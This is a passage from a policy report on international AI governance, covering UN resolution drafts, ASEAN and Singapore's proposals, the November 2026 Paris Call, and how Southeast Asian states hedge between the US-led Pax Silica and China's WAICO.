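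At the UN, member states negotiate resolutions under the guidance of one or two ambassadors rather than a host. Costa Rica, a developing country, and Spain led the negotiation and drafting of the resolution that created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a scientific panel. Several drafts are public, and one clause in them shows how wording changes during negotiations.

The United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), the second revised draft, used the phrase "non-military domain" only to describe an earlier agreement, the Global Digital Compact. The next draft applied the phrase to the resolution itself, and by the draft of 17 July 2025 it also covered "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue". Negotiators had gradually ruled out discussion of military AI in the new forum. A small mission in New York could follow these changes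 by reading the drafts. The drafts do not identify who asked for the changes, however, so a historian could not use them to prove which state or region was responsible.

### The secretary-general speaks

ASEAN's secretary-general, Kao Kim Hourn, can address meetings to which few Southeast Asian leaders are invited. Under the ASEAN Charter, he presents ASEAN's views within guidelines its members have approved. He can therefore repeat what all eleven governments have accepted, or speak generally enough that none of them objects.

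Kao's message developed between two speeches given eleven months apart. In *Special Address at the ASEAN AI Malaysia Summit 2025*, Kao (2025) cited the UN advisory body's figure of 118 countries outside the main AI governance initiatives and asked for an inclusive framework in which every nation could help set ethical standards.

In Shanghai on 18 July 2026, at a high-level meeting connected to China's annual AI conference, Kao left out the figure and warned that, without "universal rules", delay would make safe AI harder to achieve. He also proposed that ASEAN and China coordinate more closely on standards, capacity-building, and norms for safety and cross-border data. This proposal was more specific than the request in Kuala Lumpur, but he made it to one great power. He hoped the partnership would help a "broader coalition" shape AI governance alongside the largest powers.

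Kao's speech put ASEAN's interest in these subjects on record, which has some value when officials later look for partners. But he did not propose a clause, a deadline or a body to do the work, so if a later global text includes capacity-building, nobody will be able to tell whether the speech influenced it. He also spoke eleven days after the UN's first Dialogue session closed, so the earliest session the speech could affect is the next one, in 2027.

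### Singapore's proposal at the UN

A capable member state can be more specific than a secretary-general because it needs nobody's permission. In September 2026, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, called for common rules, testing standards and possibly a new international institution to manage AI risks in his country's national statement at the UN, according to CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* (2026).

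A few days earlier, Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state, had explained what Singapore wanted governments to agree on. Lee (2026), in *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*, reports three requests:

- credible and more consistent ways to evaluate what models can do, especially in cyber operations, biological research and acting on their own
- agreement on when a test result should trigger extra safeguards, such as limits on the tools a model can reach
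- arrangements for reporting serious incidents, and communication channels that stay open "even when competition is intense"

Tan did not want every country to regulate AI in the same way. That makes the proposal easier for Singapore's neighbours to accept, since Vietnam and the Philippines could keep different laws and still use the same incident form.

Singapore had backed a call by the leaders of Finland and Norway for international oversight of frontier models. Karadeglija (2026), in *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, counts 20 countries behind the joint statement, including Germany, South Africa and Turkey, while Lee reports more than 20. The signatories wanted UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Balakrishnan's proposal came after the joint statement and is similar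 enough that the two probably reinforced each other. On the day of the statement's release, President Donald Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

Singapore promoted some of the region's concerns more than others. Incident reporting would help all eleven ASEAN members, and Singapore's engineers can explain what a useful report contains. But Tan's three requests did not include testing in local languages or one of the risks in ASEAN's October 2025 declaration, uneven technical capacity. A capable state naturally raises the problems it sees most clearly. Singapore does not share Cambodia's shortage of trained officials, and ASEAN's rules do not oblige it to raise that shortage in New York.

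### The BRICS statement of 2025

Governments can also work together across regions. At their summit in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025, the leaders of BRICS adopted a separate statement on the global governance of AI. By then the group included Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, along with newer members such as Egypt, Ethiopia and Indonesia. The leaders wanted the UN at the centre of AI governance and more help with capacity-building for developing countries.

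A statement like this has more political weight than a secretary-general's speech because heads of government adopt it and their diplomats can quote it in later negotiations. It also came at a useful moment, between the June and mid-July drafts of the UN resolution. The General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote in late August (UN General Assembly, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, 2025).

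UN members had already agreed in September 2024 to create both the panel and the Dialogue, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*, so BRICS was supporting an outcome that was well under way. Its support may have made that outcome more secure by showing that China, India and Brazil were all behind it.

BRICS is also poorly suited to presenting a regional position. Indonesia was the only ASEAN country that was a full member, and it had no mandate to speak for the rest of ASEAN. Ethiopia and Egypt did not represent the African Union. Within the group, Ethiopia has to negotiate any request with China and Russia, which have their own reasons for preferring the UN to US-led forums.

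### The UN Dialogue and its scientific panel

States can also raise a demand in the two UN bodies that the August 2025 resolution created. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members and writes an annual report that assesses existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The report informs governments but does not prescribe policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting where governments and others discuss the report and share their experience.

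The resolution requires geographical balance on the panel and allows no more than two members of the same nationality, but no region has a fixed number of seats. The members serve as individual experts, so an Indonesian scientist on the panel would not represent Indonesia or ASEAN. IISD's *UN drives global cooperation on AI governance* reports that the Secretary-General found candidates through an open call. The General Assembly appoints the members. A regional body could ask its governments to back the same strong candidates, but it cannot instruct those candidates once they are appointed.

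A region can influence the panel more reliably through evidence. The panel found that machine translation had turned "antibiotics" into "insecticides", the kind of error a health worker would notice even if a laboratory in California missed it. The African Hub in Cape Town or a university in Phnom Penh could publish similar findings.

The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Its co-chairs were Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports delegations from 163 countries, with more than 60 ministers and over 3,000 participants in all. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives higher figures of more than 170 countries and 4,200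 participants. By either count, far more countries attended than have endorsed any AI summit text.

Attending did not give each delegation much time to speak. eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the programme, lists a two-hour plenary for governments on the opening day. If all 163 delegations had spoken, each would have had about 44 seconds. That afternoon, the session on AI's social, cultural and linguistic effects ran at the same time as the session on capacity-building. A government that had sent one official had to choose between two subjects that developing countries care about most.

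A regional body could help with both problems. One speaker can use several countries' speaking time to make a single detailed request, and neighbours can divide the parallel sessions among themselves. Before the meeting, its co-chairs also invited states and other groups to volunteer to co-chair the thematic discussions, according to Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue*. Co-chairing a discussion is more useful than giving another short speech because a co-chair can influence what ends up in the discussion's record.

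The Dialogue's main product is a summary by the co-chairs. Governments do not negotiate it line by line, so no single state can strike out a point that many others raised, but it also commits no government to anything. In Shanghai, Kao relayed the meeting's closing message that success would depend partly on what governments did before they met again in 2027.

### Following one demand from text to text

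Capacity-building is the easiest demand to trace because nearly every text includes it in some form. It usually means training officials and researchers, and sometimes providing computing power and data.

| Date | Text | How it treats capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2024 | UN General Assembly resolution 78/311 | Has "capacity-building" in its title |
| July 2024 | African Union AI strategy | Plans for skills, infrastructure and cooperation |
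| February 2025 | Paris summit statement | Urges help for developing countries "so they can build AI capacities" |
| October 2025 | ASEAN AI Safe declaration | Lists uneven technical capacity among the risks |
| February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | Affordable access to AI resources, and skills, through voluntary measures |
| July 2026 | UN Dialogue, co-chairs' summary | Closing AI divides and strengthening capacity and infrastructure |

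The wording changed from one meeting to the next, but none of the changes made any government responsible for paying. In Paris, participants stressed the need to assist developing countries, which implied that someone would provide the assistance. In New Delhi, the emphasis moved to access through voluntary tools. In Geneva, infrastructure became a recurring theme alongside capacity.

Some participants saw financing as the missing part. The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, told the Geneva meeting that commitments needed financing and measurable progress (*SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026*, 2026). The UN Secretary-General had already given the General Assembly a report on voluntary ways to finance AI capacity-building. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025)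 lists that report among the UN's efforts. CADE's short list of themes from Geneva includes capacity but not financing.

Regional influence on this wording must mostly be inferred. The only direct evidence is that the Paris statement names the African Union strategy. This proves that the drafters knew of the strategy and were willing to cite it, but not that the sentence on capacity-building came from it. The UN General Assembly had adopted a China-led resolution on capacity-building shortly before the AU released its strategy, and officials in Addis Ababa, Paris and New Delhi could all have taken the phrase from that resolution.

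The evidence for ASEAN's influence is weaker still. Its leaders named uneven capacity as a risk in October 2025, and capacity appeared in the New Delhi text four months later. But India had its own reasons to include it, and there is no public record of an ASEAN amendment.

Civil society groups carried some material directly from New Delhi to Geneva. The Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) reports that a group of organisations made submissions to the UN Dialogue during and after the Indian summit, and that its members heard from the co-chairs straight after the Geneva session. The submissions are dated and addressed to a particular meeting, so researchers can compare them with the summary. Regional bodies could make their influence easier to check by publishing their proposals in the same way.

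Testing in local languages would be a better measure of influence because it is a more distinctive request. Ministers in Seoul recognised the need for it in 2024. The agenda of the later UN Dialogue covered the "linguistic" implications of AI, a broader subject that could include testing. Companies in New Delhi made the most specific promise, which was on multilingual benchmarks. If ASEAN asked for published safety results in Khmer, Lao and Tetum, and a later global text included that request, its source would be clear.

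### The Paris meeting of November 2026

On 9 November 2026, France hosted a meeting on AI security that was arranged at much shorter notice than a summit. Japan's chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, said Tokyo had received the schedule in the second half of the previous week, according to UA.News' *Japan's Takaichi calls for international AI cooperation*. The meeting was on a Monday, so Japan had about four days' notice at most.

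Around fifty people took part, in person or by video. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), the Élysée listed the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, as well as the US Treasury secretary. The UN and the OECD sent representatives, and the heads of seven AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, also joined. The list includes no regional body, and Sierra Leone is the only African country and the only low- or middle-income country on it.

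The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a voluntary declaration. Its signatories plan a common framework for evaluating advanced models, building on the work of the Institute Network, and a public collection of non-sensitive test results. They also agreed to strengthen early warning and the reporting of serious incidents, including those in which people lose control of a system. Developers agreed to let qualified independent experts evaluate their models. These commitments are close to Tan's requests in September, and a working warning system is what Australia lacked during the Medicare breach.

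Six states signed the declaration: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026), citing the Canadian prime minister's office, also lists ten companies and four civil-society organisations as signatories. The companies include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Britain and Sierra Leone attended but are not on the list. The text relies on the Institute Network's work, but only two of the network's ten members, Canada and France, signed it.

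Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* lists Japan among the endorsers, but this appears to be a mistake. According to ASCII.jp's *高市首相、フロンティアAIの「制御の喪失」リスクに言及* (2026), the Japanese government decided not to join the declaration, and Kihara explained that Japan should not prejudge a particular approach while still considering its response. Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, did sign.

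There is little evidence that Japan refused because of the late notice. Kihara's stated reason concerned the substance. As a G7 member, Japan had also been in talks since September on France's related plan for testing and incident-sharing, so the main ideas were not new to it. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told the meeting that there were several ways to oversee frontier AI, and she promoted the G7's Hiroshima Process, which Japan had started. Jiji Press' *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (2026) reports that she also wants Japan to host an AI summit soon. A government with its own process and summit plans has reason not to endorse someone else's text early. Less than a week later, Japan and Singapore both signed a US-led declaration on AI supply chains, according to Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026).

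A four-day deadline would still have been a serious obstacle for a regional body. Japan has a large foreign ministry, an AI safety institute and a prime minister who could join a call at ten in the evening. ASEAN would have had to send a draft to eleven capitals, wait for the smallest ministries to find someone to read it, and reach consensus. Neither ASEAN nor the much larger African Union could easily have done all this over a weekend.

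The Call remains open to new signatories, but governments that join late would be signing a text that others wrote. A regional body has a better opportunity to influence the parts that the signatories have not yet worked out, such as the common evaluation framework and a possible mechanism for international cooperation. It could still ask for the framework to include language tests and for non-signatories to receive warnings through the mechanism.

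### Universal forums and small groups

The UN took more than 21 months from deciding to hold a Dialogue to opening its first session. France went from its September talks with the G7 to a signed declaration in about two months. AI developers release several generations of models in the time the UN took, so speed matters. The small group also obtained promises from three of the companies whose models a warning system would have to cover, while the UN session ended with a summary of the discussion.

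A small group can give a poor country a better hearing. If Sierra Leone attended the universal meeting in Geneva, it was one of at least 163 delegations, whereas in Paris its leader was one of about fifty participants. But Sierra Leone was there because France invited it, and it had no mandate from the rest of Africa. According to Brookings, France had also brought Kenya, Egypt, Brazil and India into the G7's discussions earlier in the year. These countries took part as individual guests, and a different host could leave them out next time.

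Zeng and colleagues argue for a UN-centred system of AI governance because AI risks cross borders, so rules that cover only some states leave gaps. Their report was written for the World Internet Conference, an organisation based in Beijing. Universal membership also protects countries that might not be invited to a summit. But it cannot by itself make the leading powers cooperate, and the summits have not solved that problem either. The United States rejected international control of AI at the General Assembly and declined to sign the Paris summit declaration.

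The choice also depends on the demand. Incident warnings require a few companies and governments to act quickly, and waiting for 193 states to agree on the form would leave everyone less safe. A small group of rich countries can promise funding for capacity-building without hearing from the people who will use it, so developing countries have more reason to insist on the UN when they seek that funding.

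A small group's text can also reach a wider forum later. Britain intends to put AI at the forefront of its G20 presidency in 2027, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The African Union has been a full member of the G20 since 2023, so it would have a seat there that it lacked in Paris. ASEAN is not a member, but G20 hosts commonly invite its chair, which will be Singapore in 2027.

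Regional bodies can settle some positions in advance, since they cannot make their members decide in four days. ASEAN's digital ministers could approve a one-page list of standing requests, such as asking developers to test safeguards in the region's official languages and to send incident warnings to every affected government. These requests put duties on companies rather than ministries, so they should be easier than most to pass by consensus. Kao, or whichever member gets the next late invitation, could then put them forward the same day.

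## American and Chinese coalitions and hedging by smaller states

Some decisions about AI are starting to force ASEAN governments to choose between Washington and Beijing, although asking AI companies to test their safeguards in Khmer or Lao does not. In December 2025, the United States launched Pax Silica, an initiative on trusted supply chains for advanced technology. China followed in July 2026 with the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Seven ASEAN members have joined WAICO and at least one has joined Pax Silica. American officials have drafted a letter telling partners that they cannot belong to both camps.

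### American exports and Pax Silica

In *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), the White House described AI as a race the United States had to win. It wanted to sell allies and partners the whole American "stack" (chips, models, software, applications and standards) so that they would not buy a rival's. It also planned to counter Chinese influence in the international bodies that govern AI. Buying the whole stack is convenient for a ministry with few engineers because the parts already work together, but the ministry may later find it hard to replace a part with another country's product.

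Pax Silica covers the supply chain behind the AI stack, from critical minerals and energy to semiconductors and data centres. A timeline by the Washington think tank ITIF (2026) lists seven countries that signed the founding declaration: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026, it had 25 signatories, and 35 countries had signed a separate AI Opportunity Statement. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) reports that nine parties joined in June alone and describes the aim as reducing global dependence on China. Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that the State Department has always said Pax Silica is more about AI than about chips. Some Indian media nonetheless presented it as a semiconductor club.

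On 15 November 2026, within a week of the Paris meeting on AI security, Japan and Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration on supply chains with the United States, Australia, India, Israel, South Korea, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. In the text, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), the ten signatories declared that economic security is fundamental to national security. They also reaffirmed that they would help one another enforce their "respective policies" for stopping anyone from gaining improper access to, or power over, critical infrastructure and sensitive technology.

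The word "respective" lets Singapore keep its own policies, so Singapore did not promise in this passage to copy American export controls. Members could take on firmer commitments later through the five proposed working groups, which cover policy frameworks that favour innovation, the adoption of AI in key sectors, supply-chain cooperation, "safe harbors" and security hubs, and AI security and resilience. None is specifically about testing models for dangerous capabilities.

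The declaration defines sensitive technology broadly, to include goods, software and knowledge that would give "hostile actors" a military or intelligence advantage or "undue economic leverage over the participants" if they acquired it, according to The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026). Economic leverage could cover much ordinary commerce, so how the working groups interpret the phrase will matter more to a trading state like Singapore than the declaration itself.

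Members hope to gain investment. The Philippines is offering land on the island of Luzon in return for a place in the supply chain. It has proposed a 4,000-acre industrial centre there for advanced electronics, starting at New Clark City. The centre would be the first of its kind among the members, according to the Philstar report *Greta Thunberg joins opposition to Pax Silica ahead of Philippines' signing* (2026). Opponents fear that the project will damage the environment and displace the farming and fishing communities that already use the land.

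### Whether a country can join both

American officials have moved towards demanding exclusivity. In January 2026, Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who designed Pax Silica, said he did not want a "purity test" that would leave Washington without friends. By August, however, Reuters had seen a draft State Department letter that, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), is addressed to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement. The draft describes the Pax Silica declaration as a commitment that a country cannot combine with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own".

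The draft is undated, and Reuters could not establish whether the department would send it. The department declined to comment. The draft is evidence of what some officials want, but it is not a rule. Kazakhstan, for one, has joined both Pax Silica and WAICO.

The draft also never names China. Brookings points out that the wording could therefore apply to projects unconnected with Beijing, including independent cooperation among middle powers. ASEAN AI Safe, which shares knowledge and trains officials, seems an unlikely target. A Southeast Asian plan to buy computing power jointly would be more at risk, because American officials could say it duplicates their own supply-chain work.

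### China's offer and WAICO

China presents itself as the power that wants everyone included. It called for respecting national sovereignty and treating AI as a global public good under the UN in its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative. Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the UN Charter and works for the "healthy, orderly development" of AI.

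SESEC, a European project that follows standards policy in China, gives the fullest public list of WAICO's members in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. The list has 37 members, including eight that joined after the ceremony. Most are in Asia, Africa and Latin America, and they range from Brazil and South Africa to Russia, Iran and Belarus. The Russian site Klerk.ru lists 38 signatories and gives 26 November 2026 as the date the agreement takes effect, though this may refer only to Russia's decree accepting it.

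WAICO has a more formal structure than Pax Silica. A council of members makes decisions, a secretariat in Shanghai carries them out, and the council can create working groups and admit observers. SESEC lists three priorities: building AI capacity in developing countries, matching countries that need technology with those that can supply it, and supporting the UN's role. The agreement includes safe and trustworthy AI among its aims, but the priorities are mostly about access and industry.

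President Xi Jinping promised that, alongside the new organisation, China would fund 5,000 AI research projects, as well as training programmes and cooperation centres, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why Sovereign Infrastructure Is Emerging as the Next Competitive Advantage*. The summit texts from Paris and New Delhi did not specify who had to provide this kind of help. The government of a country such as Laos may value a funded place on a Chinese course more than further summit language on capacity-building.

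Chinese companies and standards bodies also stand to gain. Engineers who train on Chinese systems are likely to buy and recommend them later, much as officials who study the Hiroshima code will draw on it. SESEC leaves open whether WAICO will accommodate different approaches or lead members to adopt Chinese standards. Xi's tone was more competitive when he opened the World AI Conference the day after the signing. He called for a "just and equitable" system of governance and warned against "overstretching the national security concept", which The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* interprets as a rebuke of American policy.

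WAICO held its first summit in Beijing in November. Iran proposed a department for AI ethics, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. At the summit, an Iranian diplomat accused the United States and Israel of using AI in a deadly attack on a school. Malaysia and Kenya do not have to endorse such speeches, but they have to explain to Washington why they belong to an organisation where members make them.

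### The dialogue between the two powers

Washington and Beijing also announced a bilateral dialogue on AI in late September 2026, after Presidents Trump and Xi met. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the American announcement also covered a channel for AI incidents. In November, before an Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, China's ambassador in Washington invited the United States to join WAICO, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*. China risked little by inviting the United States, which was unlikely to accept, and the invitation made the demand for exclusivity look one-sided.

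Smaller states benefit if the dialogue keeps a dispute over AI from becoming a crisis. They may also find it easier to keep ties with both powers while the two are talking. However, other governments do not receive warnings through a channel between the United States and China. Australia would not have learned of the Medicare breach that way, and nothing announced so far obliges either side to share what it learns with countries such as Indonesia or Kenya.

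### What counts as hedging

The political scientist Cheng-Chwee Kuik gave an influential definition of hedging in *The Essence of Hedging* (2008), a study of how Malaysia and Singapore responded to China's rise. In his account, a state hedges when it pursues several policies that offset one another's risks, because the stakes are high and it cannot tell how the great powers will behave. For example, it might expand trade with China while its navy trains with the American one, so that it has military ties if China becomes threatening and good relations with Beijing if the United States leaves the region.

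A neutral state refuses to favour either side and can stay out of both powers' organisations. An aligned state commits to one side in return for protection or access. A hedging state accepts benefits from both and deliberately keeps conflicting policies. It usually does so quietly and for itself, unlike the members of the non-aligned bloc that some writers now want smaller states to form.

*Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) applies the idea to AI and treats hedging as insurance. A government that adopts one power's standards, rebuilds its supply chains around them and trains its engineers to use them cannot easily undo those choices. Waiting, or keeping a second supplier, lets a government change course if the technology or the politics turns out differently than expected.

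Almost any country that trades with both powers could call itself a hedger, so the term needs a stricter test. One test is whether the government maintains the second relationship even when relying on one power would save money or avoid irritating the first partner. A ministry that buys the cheapest product each year may end up with both American and Chinese systems without having insured itself against anything.

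### The eleven ASEAN members

The table shows where ASEAN's members stood in November 2026. The Chinese foreign ministry's announcement lists Indonesia and Laos among WAICO's founders. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) reproduces a notice that confirms Brunei and Vietnam signed on 31 July. For Cambodia, Malaysia and Myanmar, the table relies on SESEC's list.

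| ASEAN member | Pax Silica | WAICO | Institute Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brunei | No | Joined July 2026 | No |
| Cambodia | No | Founder | No |
| Indonesia | No | Founder | No |
| Laos | No | Founder | No |
| Malaysia | No | Founder | No |
| Myanmar | No | Founder | No |
| Philippines | Reported signatory; framework agreement still unsigned | No | No |
| Singapore | Founding signatory | No | Founding member |
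| Thailand | No | No | No |
| Timor-Leste | No | No | No |
| Vietnam | No | Joined July 2026 | No |

Reports differ on whether the Philippines has joined Pax Silica. Wong, Babic and Ilovski (2026), in *ASEAN can still hedge between America and China on AI*, write that it and Singapore were the two ASEAN members that had signed on by September. Philstar reported two months later that the country was still moving towards joining and that its Board of Investments expected it to sign a framework agreement before the end of the year. Both reports would be right if Manila had endorsed the declaration and left the more detailed agreement for later, as it may have done. The Philippines was not among the ten signatories in San Francisco.

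Wong and colleagues also write that Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand have "stayed out of the fray". None of the three has joined Pax Silica, but Malaysia and Indonesia helped found WAICO, so only Thailand has stayed out of both.

ASEAN has members in both coalitions, a seat in the Institute Network through Singapore, and AI projects with China and Japan. On 26 October 2025, its leaders adopted the declaration on ASEAN AI Safe and met President Trump. According to the chair's statement (ASEAN, 2025), they welcomed both the endorsement of a US-led ASEAN Roadmap on AI and American engagement with the ASEAN Working Group on AI Governance. ASEAN AI Safe supports that working group, and its secretariat may help run sandboxes for the China-ASEAN industry centre.

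This spread is useful, but it is not a regional hedge in Kuik's sense, because no ASEAN body chose it and the members have no arrangement for sharing what each gains. If the United States cut Vietnam off from a model, Singapore's place in Pax Silica would help Vietnam only if Singapore could pass on its access, which American export rules might forbid.

ASEAN members could share information more easily. Singapore can tell the others what the Pax Silica working groups are considering, and Indonesia can do the same for WAICO's council. ASEAN's digital ministers could also agree that membership in either coalition will not affect a country's place in regional projects. All eleven governments would have to accept even that modest rule, including those hoping for money from one side.

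The membership lists are also a poor guide to whose technology countries use. Indonesia is a founder of WAICO, yet a data centre campus on its island of Batam will use American chips. According to Wong and colleagues, the campus will run 170,000 Nvidia accelerators from early 2027. An Australian firm will operate it and a company headquartered in Singapore is helping to develop it, while Indonesia supplies the land and power.

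The signatures also show different levels of commitment. Laos sent its deputy prime minister to Shanghai, whereas the acting head of Vietnam's embassy in Beijing signed for Vietnam two weeks later. Vietnam may simply have had scheduling problems, or it may have wanted to join without drawing much attention.

Outside Asia, Kenya has made the most use of the remaining freedom to work with both coalitions. It is the only country in both WAICO and the Institute Network, so it can accept Chinese training for its officials and still help write the fraud tests that Singapore and Britain use.

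### Malaysia

Malaysia has more of these ties than most of its neighbours. It plans to host the ASEAN AI Safe secretariat, helped found WAICO, and buys American chips for a growing data centre industry. Its government describes the policy as neutrality. According to Wong and colleagues, a former trade and industry minister said this included access to chips from both Nvidia and Huawei. This is hedging by Kuik's definition, because a hedging government wants two suppliers in case it loses access to one, while a strictly neutral government could just buy whichever chips were cheaper.

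Malaysia has some bargaining power because it does 13% of the world's outsourced semiconductor assembly, testing and packaging, and American and Chinese firms would lose time and money if they had to move that work. However, electrical and electronic goods make up 44.3% of Malaysia's exports, so it cannot easily defy either of the powers whose companies buy from it.

Malaysia's trade agreement with the United States could narrow its choices further. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim and President Trump signed the *Agreement between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025, the same day as the ASEAN AI Safe declaration. If the United States restricts imports from a third country on economic or national security grounds, Malaysia is to adopt a measure of equivalent effect or agree on a timetable for one. The same clause protects Malaysia's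 "sovereign interests", which gives it some grounds to refuse. Another clause lets the United States end the agreement if Malaysia makes a new trade deal with a country that jeopardises essential American interests.

WAICO is not a trade deal, so membership probably does not trigger the second clause. The first clause is a bigger problem for a country that is hedging. If the United States restricted imports of Chinese AI equipment, Malaysia could come under pressure to do the same, and the US decision would shrink its second source of chips. These terms constrain Malaysia only if the agreement is in force, which requires both governments to complete their domestic procedures and notify each other.

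Malaysia's hedge is stronger in diplomacy than in technology. The country can sit on WAICO's council and host a Japanese-supported ASEAN office in the same year. Building real technological alternatives takes engineers, and Wong and colleagues report that Malaysia needs 50,000 but produces only 5,000 engineering graduates a year. Without enough people to run both Nvidia and Huawei hardware, the government has less choice between them than its access to both suggests.

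Hosting ASEAN AI Safe may be the least risky part of Malaysia's policy, because both the United States and China would like to help teach officials how to evaluate chatbots. But Malaysia's position in WAICO could become a problem if the network's secretariat wanted confidential test results from American companies. Malaysia would then need to show that the secretariat keeps its files separate from anything the government shares with WAICO in Shanghai.

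### Why safety testing suits a hedging state

A government can use the same test to check whether an American or a Chinese model gives dangerous advice in Malay, so it can invest in testing without saying which power it prefers. The results also help it hedge, because it needs to know how the alternatives behave to switch suppliers sensibly.

Tran also sees a source of influence for technically capable states with good relations on both sides. Advanced models are so complex that even full access to their internal workings may not explain a particular answer, and rival governments do not trust each other's assurances. Buyers and regulators therefore rely more on certification, audits and disclosure. A state that offers these services can help decide what counts as adequate evidence. Singapore's testing toolkit and annotation guides fit this account.

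Trust is the weak point of hedging. Singapore has now signed an American-led declaration on protecting technology from hostile actors, and officials in Beijing may wonder whether a Singaporean audit of a Chinese model has some other purpose. The Institute Network has a similar problem, since the American government describes its participation as a way to counter authoritarian influence. A hedging state could reduce such doubts by publishing its methods and running the same tests on every supplier's models.

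Testers also have uneven access to the two countries' models. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the files that anyone with suitable computers can use to run the model, so a laboratory in Hanoi can test those models without permission. The leading American models are mostly closed, so an outside tester depends on the company for early access and for any information beyond the model's answers. An honest testing programme could therefore publish many more faults in Chinese systems simply because testers can examine them more closely.

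Even excellent testing does not give a government another supplier. If a hospital network stores its records on one company's cloud and has built its software around that company's model, the ministry may learn of a problem from a test but have no quick way to replace the system.

Access to American AI models can disappear quickly. According to Brookings, an American export-control directive in June 2026 required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. A ministry abroad that had tested Fable 5 thoroughly and found it safe lost access too.

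A backup AI system is worth buying if it reduces expected losses by more than it costs. Suppose a health ministry has a 5% chance each year of losing its main AI system, and the loss would cost $300 million without a backup but $50 million with one. The backup reduces the expected loss by $12.5 million a year (5% of $250 million), so it is worth buying at $10 million a year. Now suppose the backup comes from a different company but runs on chips or a cloud service controlled by the same foreign government, and would fail in four out of five of the cases when the main system did. It would then reduce the expected loss by only $2.5 million a year, which is less than it costs.

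The figures are invented, and a cautious government might pay more than the expected saving, as households do for fire insurance. But the figures show why counting suppliers can be misleading. If an Indonesian hospital runs one American model and one Chinese model on the same Nvidia-based cloud, a single export order could stop both.

### Four strategies compared

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) starts from the view that no middle power can be self-sufficient in AI and recommends four ways to gain some control.

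| Strategy | What a government does | Example | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialise | Makes itself hard to replace in one part of the supply chain | The Netherlands, home of the chip-equipment maker ASML | Heavy investment in a niche that may lose its value |
| Align | Commits to one power's technology in return for access | United Arab Emirates | Little protection if the stronger partner changes its mind |
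| Share | Pools money, rules and purchasing with other countries | European Union | Needs trust and discipline among members |
| Hedge | Combines foreign suppliers and builds its own systems where independence matters most | Japan | Skilled staff, higher costs and suspicion from several sides |

Governments can combine these approaches. Malaysia already specialises somewhat in chip packaging, but its 13% market share makes it much easier to replace than ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines. Japan and Singapore, which Chatham House considers well suited to hedging, are both in Pax Silica. They can align with Washington on supply chains and still use other countries' models, as long as nobody enforces the exclusivity terms in the draft letter.

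Hedging in this sense concerns how a state buys and builds technology, whereas Kuik's definition covers foreign policy as a whole. Chatham House advises governments to require compatible systems in public contracts, keep independent capacity for defence and essential services, and arrange substitute suppliers in advance. These measures require officials who can write the contracts and engineers who can make American, European and Chinese parts work together. Cambodia and Laos have few of either, and Wong and colleagues conclude that capacity-building matters far more than hedging for such countries.

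### The case for alignment

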